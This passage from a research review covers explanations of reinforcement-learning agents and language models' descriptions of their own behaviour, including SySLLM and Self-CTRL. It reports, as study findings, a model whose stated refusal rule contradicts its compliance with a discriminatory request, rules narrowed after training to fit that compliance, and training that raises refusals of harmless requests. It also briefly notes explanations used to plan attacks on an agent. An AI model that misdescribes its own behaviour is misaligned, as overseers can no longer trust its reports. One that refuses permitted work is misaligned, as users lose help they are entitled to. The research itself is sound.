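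The written descriptions suggest that some participants combined information from the clips and the maps. Participants who saw selected clips were better at naming the agents' goals, and those who saw maps more often mentioned that an agent attended to the area around Pac-Man. Descriptions averaged 2.13 points with both selected clips and maps and 1.50 with selected clips alone, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.088).

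Many others seem to have ignored the maps or misread them. Fewer than a third of the justifications from people who had seen maps mentioned them. Widely spread attention meant that an agent had not yet learned what was important, but some people in pilot studies thought such an agent was good because they assumed it was considering more information. Huber and colleagues also found that their maps did not distinguish between specific actions. If the maps for "left" and "right" look alike, nobody can use them to tell which of two contradictory statements about the agent is correct.

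### Selected scenes with reward decomposition

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with something easier to read. Reward decomposition trains the agent to estimate each kind of reward separately, and the agent chooses the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

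where c stands for a kind of reward, such as the reward for driving fast. A bar chart then shows how much of each kind the agent expects from an action.

They ran one study with a car on a simulated motorway and another with Pac-Man. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 127 people in the first and 159 in the second. Each person saw either frequent states or selected ones, with or without the bars, and then judged which of two rewards an agent valued more, for example speed or driving in the right-hand lane.

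The bars significantly improved people's judgements in both studies. Selecting important states helped only in Pac-Man, and only for people who saw no bars. In both studies, people who saw selected states with bars did not do significantly better overall than those who saw frequent states with bars. Septon and colleagues point to exceptions where an agent's preferences were close together. For a car that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55 percent of judgements were correct with selected states and bars, and 44 percent with frequent states and bars. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so this is weak evidence for combining selected states with bars.

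There are also reasons to be careful about the success of the bars. Participants who saw bars got still images while the others got videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups. The task also suited the bars, since it asked about preferences between rewards and the bars show expected rewards directly. In Pac-Man, the researchers even determined the correct answers partly from the agents' estimates, which are the quantities the bars show.

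The largest bar may not be the reason for an action. Suppose the warehouse robot expects 10 points from deliveries whether it recharges or goes forward, but an energy penalty of 1 point if it recharges and 3 if it goes forward. Deliveries have the largest bar for both actions, but only the energy penalty differs, so it determines the choice. People in the motorway study could compare the bars for all actions, but those in the Pac-Man study saw bars only for the action the agent chose, so they could not tell which reward had determined the choice.

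Neither study shows how people deal with contradictory explanations. All the scenes and scores for an agent came from the same policy, and the researchers did not add a condition in which two explanations conflicted. They also did not ask participants to predict an agent's next action from a single image, a task in the CAPS user study. Researchers could test the effect of a conflict by showing some people the two original warehouse sentences and others a version with the exceptions written out, then asking both groups what a robot with a low battery does at a blocked aisle. Asking how satisfied they are would probably not be enough, because in the studies by Septon and colleagues, people who saw bars made better judgements than those who saw only videos but were not noticeably more confident or satisfied.

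### Risk scores on a policy graph

Local scores can also go directly into a global explanation. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) adds them to the policy graphs of CAPS, which group similar states and label the groups in words. It trains two estimators for a finished policy, one for the future reward of an action in a state and one for the future cost of violating safety constraints. Each group in the graph shows the average of each estimate over its states, and each arrow shows whether the task or safety motivates the action.

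The averages can hide the dangerous states that a safety engineer most needs to know about. Suppose a group contains 20 states, with an estimated risk of 0.01 in 19 of them and 0.90 in the other. The graph would show an average risk of about 0.05. A local explanation of the dangerous state would show 0.90, which an operator who had seen only the graph would not expect. Showing the highest risk in each group next to the average would reveal such states without adding any groups.

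Shefin and colleagues report errors below 33.5 percent in the graph's risk estimates on two safety benchmarks, even when an attacker interfered with the agent. That is still a large error when deciding whether a robot may operate near people. In a user study with nine conditions, xSRL and plain CAPS graphs led to similar accuracy, and both did better than local explanations alone. Adding the local estimates therefore did not clearly improve people's understanding of the agent, although Shefin and colleagues had expected the combination to do better than either part.

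The evidence is stronger that explanations can help find an agent's weaknesses. Researchers used them to plan attacks on an agent, and attacking it half the time reduced its safety by about 72 percent. Its safety improved considerably when they added a safety shield, which can overrule dangerous actions, and a separate safe policy. These protections also change the behavior that the explanation has to describe. If the shield makes the robot stop in a state where it used to go forward, the old graph shows the wrong action for that state, and someone has to redraw it from new recordings.

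## Policy summaries written by language models, and models that describe themselves

Policy graphs, learned rules and the sentences from Hayes and Shah's method all come from lists of states, so a reader can look up the states behind each statement. A large language model can write a more readable summary of the same recording, but without such a list. Readers can compare pairs of conditions printed by Terra and colleagues' fixed template, but they have to interpret each sentence of free text before they can compare it with another.

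A language model can also be the agent that needs explaining. Its policy picks a response to each request, and people can ask it how it handles a certain kind of request. If its description and its behaviour disagree, developers can change either one through training.

### Turning a recording into prose

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, present SySLLM, which uses a language model to summarise the whole policy of another agent. It works as follows:

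1. Run the agent and translate every observation and action into words, such as "a locked door ahead, a key to the left" and "move forward".
2. Store these captions in order, with the reward and the number of the episode.
3. Give the language model the stored text, a description of the task and instructions to write a concise summary.
4. Generate several candidate summaries and keep one.

If a recording is too long for the model to read at once, SySLLM splits it, has the model summarise each part, and then has it summarise those summaries.

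This splitting can hide a conflict. Suppose the first part of the warehouse record holds the 60 states with a high battery and the second part holds the 40 with a low one. The summary of the first part might be "I wait when the aisle is blocked", which is correct in all 20 blocked-aisle states there. The second might be "I recharge when the battery is low", which is correct in 36 of 40. When the model combines the two summaries, it has only these sentences as input. It may detect that both could apply to the same state, but it no longer has the ten states that show what the robot does when both apply.

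### Whether a consensus removes contradictions

To choose among the candidates, SySLLM converts each text Tᵢ into a vector e(Tᵢ), a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then averages the K vectors and measures how far each candidate is from the average:

c = (1/K) · Σᵢ e(Tᵢ) and dᵢ = ‖e(Tᵢ) − c‖

*SySLLM* keeps the candidate summary in the middle of the ranking by distance. In an earlier version of the work, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) generated ten candidates and kept the fifth closest. They explain that the closest summaries tend to be general, while the more distant ones contain details that apply only to particular situations.

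SySLLM keeps one candidate summary whole, including any contradiction within it. It does not merge the candidates or compare their claims, although the 2026 paper describes the result as a consensus. If most candidates contain both warehouse sentences, a summary with both will be close to the average. A summary that adds "with a low battery at a blocked aisle, I sometimes recharge and sometimes wait" will probably be further away. The selection therefore filters out unusual summaries, if it works at all, and a summary may be unusual because it contains an invented claim or a correct exception. The filter is also loose, since the fifth of ten candidates is not the most typical one.

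Removing contradictions would require splitting the summary into claims, comparing them in pairs, and checking the recording whenever two claims could apply to the same state.

The published summaries show why this is harder than comparing printed conditions. One agent sees only a three-by-three window of squares and has to find a key and unlock a door. According to its summary, it moves forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns, and it also manoeuvres towards keys and doors. If the way ahead is clear and a key lies to the left, the first claim implies going forward and the second turning left. Most people would probably read the second claim as an exception to the first, and the agent may well behave that way. But the summary doesn't state the exception, so whether the claims conflict depends on what the reader assumes.

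Another agent picks its actions at random in Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft. The summary in one of the paper's tables describes its progress as sporadic and incoherent, while the longer version lists "predictable behavior". Both can be true, because the agent predictably fails even though its next action can't be predicted. But "predictable behavior" could easily mislead a reader who wants to know what the agent will do next.

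### How people judged the summaries

Six experts, all graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning, each watched a two-minute video of an agent and wrote a summary. The researchers split the experts' summaries and SySLLM's into single claims and matched them, giving one point for a full match and half a point for a partial one. On average across eight agents, SySLLM's summaries contained 84 percent of the experts' claims, and the experts accepted 84 percent of SySLLM's. Every expert rejected SySLLM's claim that an agent frequently checks for walls.

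This procedure can detect invented claims but not contradictions. An expert who accepts each of the two warehouse sentences separately gives the summary a perfect score. The experts also watched only short videos, so they may have rejected some correct claims about rare situations.

Admoni and colleagues also compare claims with performance figures, but this is weaker evidence. They cite one agent's 93 percent success rate to support the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door. An agent that approached keys and doors in a different order could succeed just as often.

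In a user study with 192 people, 75.5 percent preferred the text to clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the algorithm that Huber and colleagues used for Pac-Man. But participants given text were not significantly better at identifying the summarised agent from three short videos than those given clips, although they were significantly more confident on one of the three questions. As in the reward-bar studies by Septon and colleagues, confidence did not correspond to accuracy, so preference and confidence are poor substitutes for testing what people can predict.

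Admoni (2026) acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that summaries become harder to check against an agent's behaviour as they become more abstract and fluent.

### Scoring explanations of single actions

Language models can also explain one action at a time. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, gave seven models a state, the agent's action, some background on the task, and scores for how much each feature had influenced the action. They compared three ways of generating the explanation:

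- The model reasons step by step and answers once.
- The model criticises and revises its explanation four times, and a search algorithm decides which version to revise next. The version with the best score from an evaluator, which is also a language model, becomes the final explanation.
- The researchers first fine-tune the model on 500 explanations per task, which a stronger model wrote and people checked.

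People then scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness and fidelity. A sound explanation correctly describes the action's effect and connects it to the agent's goal. Fidelity here measures whether the explanation names the features with the highest influence scores, not how well a set of statements predicts the policy's actions. The table shows soundness in LunarLander, averaged over 15 states and three runs.

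| Model | One answer | Critique and revision | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |

For the models and methods in the table, fidelity and soundness never differed by more than 0.15, partly because an explanation with a soundness of 0 automatically gets a fidelity of 0. Scores were mostly higher in CartPole, which is simpler, and all three fine-tuned models scored 2.00 there on both criteria.

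The smallest model gained most from fine-tuning, probably because it could not evaluate its own revisions. When DeepSeek R1 did both the criticism and the evaluation, the small model's score after revision rose from 1.00 to 2.00. Revising after fine-tuning lowered its score from 1.90 to 1.48. The best models reached the top of the scale, so the test can't distinguish between them. All seven models are now old.

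Belouadah and colleagues also had three language models score the explanations by majority vote. The vote matched the human score for 76 percent of explanations on soundness and 72 percent on fidelity. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity. The 0.77 in the abstract probably comes from a later test with more low-scoring explanations.

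Both people and models scored each explanation separately. Suppose a lander is tilting left and falling fast, and the agent fires the left engine "to correct the left tilt". In a similar state, it fires the main engine "to slow the descent". Both explanations could score 2 on both criteria, but a person who has read them cannot tell which engine the agent will fire the next time the lander tilts and falls. Comparing every pair of the 15 explanations for a task would take only 105 comparisons.

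### Predicting a model from its own description

When the explained agent is a language model, the state is a concrete request and the action is the response. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. When asked about requests that encourage discrimination, the model wrote that it would not respond to those that invoke stereotypes. But when the researchers asked for an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers, it wrote one.

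In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed counterfactual simulatability as a test for such mismatches. A person or another model reads an explanation, uses it to predict how the explained model will answer related new questions, and compares the predictions with the real answers. The test resembles sufficiency, except that the reader's interpretation determines which new cases the explanation covers.

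Researchers have since used this kind of prediction to train models as well as test them. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hase and Potts on training models this way to make their written reasoning more faithful, and take one of their measures from Mayne and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that models' explanations of themselves do help to predict behaviour.

### Training the description and the behaviour to agree

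Self-CTRL pairs a concrete request x with a general question q about requests of that kind. The model generates a response y to the request and, separately, a rule r in answer to the question, without seeing one when it writes the other. A score A(r, y) is high if the rule predicts the response. Training minimises the negative of the average score:

L = −E[A(r, y)]

Either the response or the rule can change to raise the score, which gives two objectives:

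L_behaviour = −E[log p(y | x) · A(r, y)]

L_explanation = −E[log p(r | q) · A(r, y)]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a text. The first objective makes responses that fit the rule more likely, and the second makes rules that fit the response more likely. Pres and colleagues combine them as

λ · L_behaviour + (1 − λ) · L_explanation

so that λ = 0 changes only the description, λ = 1 changes only the behaviour, and λ = 0.5 changes both. At each step, the training program samples several candidate rules and scores them against one response. It then makes the rules with above-average scores more likely. It trains responses in the same way, against one fixed rule.

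### Coins with a hidden bias

The first task can be scored exactly. The model learns to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 10 and 90 percent. The training data includes example flips and a short program that gives the probability for 50 of the coins, but only flips for the other 50. Self-CTRL then trains the model's descriptions of 40 of the flips-only coins, leaving ten for testing.

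If the model produces h heads and t tails for a coin and states a probability p, the score is

A = [h · log p + t · log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

If 70 of a model's 100 flips are heads, stating a probability of 0.7 scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69 and stating 0.9 scores −0.76. The score is highest when the stated probability equals the share of heads in the model's own flips, so the training needs no information about the true probability.

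R² measures how well the stated probabilities matched the model's own flips. It is 1 for a perfect match and negative if stating the average for every coin would have been better. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 for the 40 trained coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 for the ten test coins. A comparison model that had seen the true probabilities of the other 90 coins scored about the same on the test coins (0.62). The training therefore improved the descriptions of coins that it did not include. With only ten test coins and one random seed, small differences between the models mean little.

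### Requests that a model refuses

The second task uses requests that test whether a model follows principles of conduct. The researchers sorted them into ten categories, such as privacy and hate speech, and trained on 756 requests from eight of these. For each category, the model had to describe in two or three sentences what it will not write, what it will write, and under what conditions.

No formula can decide whether a response fits such a rule, so Llama itself judges each pair eight times under different instructions, for example from a utilitarian standpoint and from an explicitly anti-utilitarian one. The score is the average verdict. Verdicts should vary more for a vague rule than for a precise one. A model that claims to refuse everything and does so would be perfectly consistent, so behaviour training also includes a reward for engaging with requests.

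They compared Self-CTRL with the untrained model and with two baselines that use the same training procedure. One baseline rewards responses without showing the judge a rule, and the other rewards rules without showing it a response. On validation requests, the rules-only baseline reached a jury score of 0.42, compared with 0.84 for Self-CTRL with λ = 0. The responses-only baseline reached 0.61, compared with 0.77 for Self-CTRL with λ = 1. Only Self-CTRL trains directly on the jury score, so other tests are more informative.

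In one such test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted which of them Llama would refuse, with and without Llama's rule. The gain from the rule is

(accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

This is 1 if the rule leads to perfect predictions and negative if it makes them worse. In a second test, Gemini read a rule and wrote new requests that, according to the rule, Llama should refuse or answer. The last column below comes from a separate set of ordinary user requests.

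| What the training changed | Gain from the rule | Predicted refusals that were correct (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.09 | 36 | 1 |
| description | 0.81 | 92 | 3 |
| both | 0.66 | 91 | 7 |
| behaviour | −0.29 | 62 | 10 |

Judging by the published figures, the rule raised Gemini's accuracy from 73 to about 95 percent after training on descriptions, but lowered it from 78.5 to about 72 percent after training on behaviour. Pres and colleagues explain that the untrained rules were vague, so fitting the behaviour to them made the model generally more cautious without making it follow their specifics. In the second test, the baseline that never showed the judge a rule did slightly better than behaviour training.

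Behaviour training made the model safer, reducing the share of successful attempts to elicit harmful responses from 15 to 0.5 percent, or to 3.5 percent when both sides changed. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 percent, an increase that users would notice, although the abstract describes it as not substantial.

### Two ways to reach agreement

The same mismatch can be resolved by changing either the model's behaviour or its stated rule. In one example, a user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements and flag people from minorities who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". Before training, the model's rule excluded discriminatory content, but the model offered to help. After behaviour training, it refused. After training on descriptions, it still offered to help, but its rule on hate speech now excluded only things like instructions for suicide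 and recipes for explosives. All eight jurors accepted this rule as consistent with the response, although they had been told to reject rules that do not address the request.

An auditor may prefer the second result because it at least reveals that the model complies, but a developer who wants the original rule to hold needs the first. The jury score is at or near its maximum in both cases, so it can't show which is better.

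Narrow rules also affect the second test, because Gemini derived that test's requests from the rules. A rule that lists only extreme harms leads to requests that almost any safety-trained model refuses, such as one for the steps to engineer a highly lethal virus. Part of the rise from 36 to 92 percent may therefore reflect easier questions. Gemini wrote the 400 borderline requests without seeing the rules, so the large gain on those is better evidence. Even there, a narrow rule may have helped mainly by leading Gemini to predict that Llama would comply with nearly everything.

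A vague rule also fits almost any response. In early attempts, models often gave "be safe" as their principle for every category, so the researchers ask for specific criteria and use a jury with different standpoints. This was not enough for Qwen3-8B, another small model, which complied with most requests from the start. With few refusals to explain, vague and precise rules received similar scores, and the rules became only slightly better at predicting behaviour. The warehouse record had the same kind of gap, since it came from a week without low batteries at blocked aisles.

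Self-CTRL also compares each rule only with responses, not with other rules. One request in the study is for harsh comebacks for a bullied character in a story. The researchers assigned it to the category for children and vulnerable people, but it would also fit their category for hostile communication. If one category's rule permitted the comebacks and the other's excluded them, the training would not detect the conflict. Applying every rule to each of the 84 test requests from the trained categories would take at most 840 judgements and would show how often two rules predict different responses.

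Changing the behaviour can't resolve such a conflict. If engineers retrained the warehouse robot to wait in all ten disputed states, "I wait when the aisle is blocked" would be right in 30 of 30 states, but "I recharge when the battery is low" would be right in only 30 of 40, down from 36. The two sentences would still name different actions for the same ten states, so someone has to rewrite at least one.

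### Whether the description gives the real reason

A rule can predict behaviour without identifying its cause, as with the robot that went to the charger because it had no orders left. Suppose a model refuses requests that sound hostile, and nearly all the hostile requests in the test data are about weapons. The rule "I refuse requests about weapons" would score well on that data, even though the model would answer a polite question about weapons and refuse a hostile one about gardening. Testing the rule on new requests can reveal this only if their tone varies independently of their topic.

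Admoni describes a more direct comparison, from work with Amir, Hallak and Ziser in 2025. It estimates how strongly each part of the input influences a language model's answer and how strongly it influences the explanation the model writes. If a model controlled the warehouse robot, one could remove the information about the aisle and measure how much the probability of "wait" and the probability of the explanation each change. Repeating this for the battery and the orders gives two sets of scores. If the aisle matters most for the answer and the battery matters most for the explanation, the explanation probably doesn't reflect the decision.

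Admoni reports that this alignment was largely unrelated to the models' task accuracy. Comparing the order of the features was more reliable than comparing the sizes of their scores. Training on preferences between explanations improved alignment without reducing accuracy. The method takes far more computation than judging a finished text because each comparison requires many altered inputs.

An explanation can pass under one approach and fail under the other. The rule about weapons would do well under Self-CTRL, but a comparison of influences could show that tone drove the refusals. Conversely, both the decision to wait and the explanation "I waited because the aisle was clear" depend on the aisle, so their influences could match even though the explanation is false. Two explanations can also pass the comparison of influences and still conflict when read as rules. In the ten disputed states,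 the aisle could be the strongest influence on both waiting and the explanation "I waited because the aisle was blocked", and the battery could be the strongest influence on both recharging and the explanation "I recharged because the battery was low".
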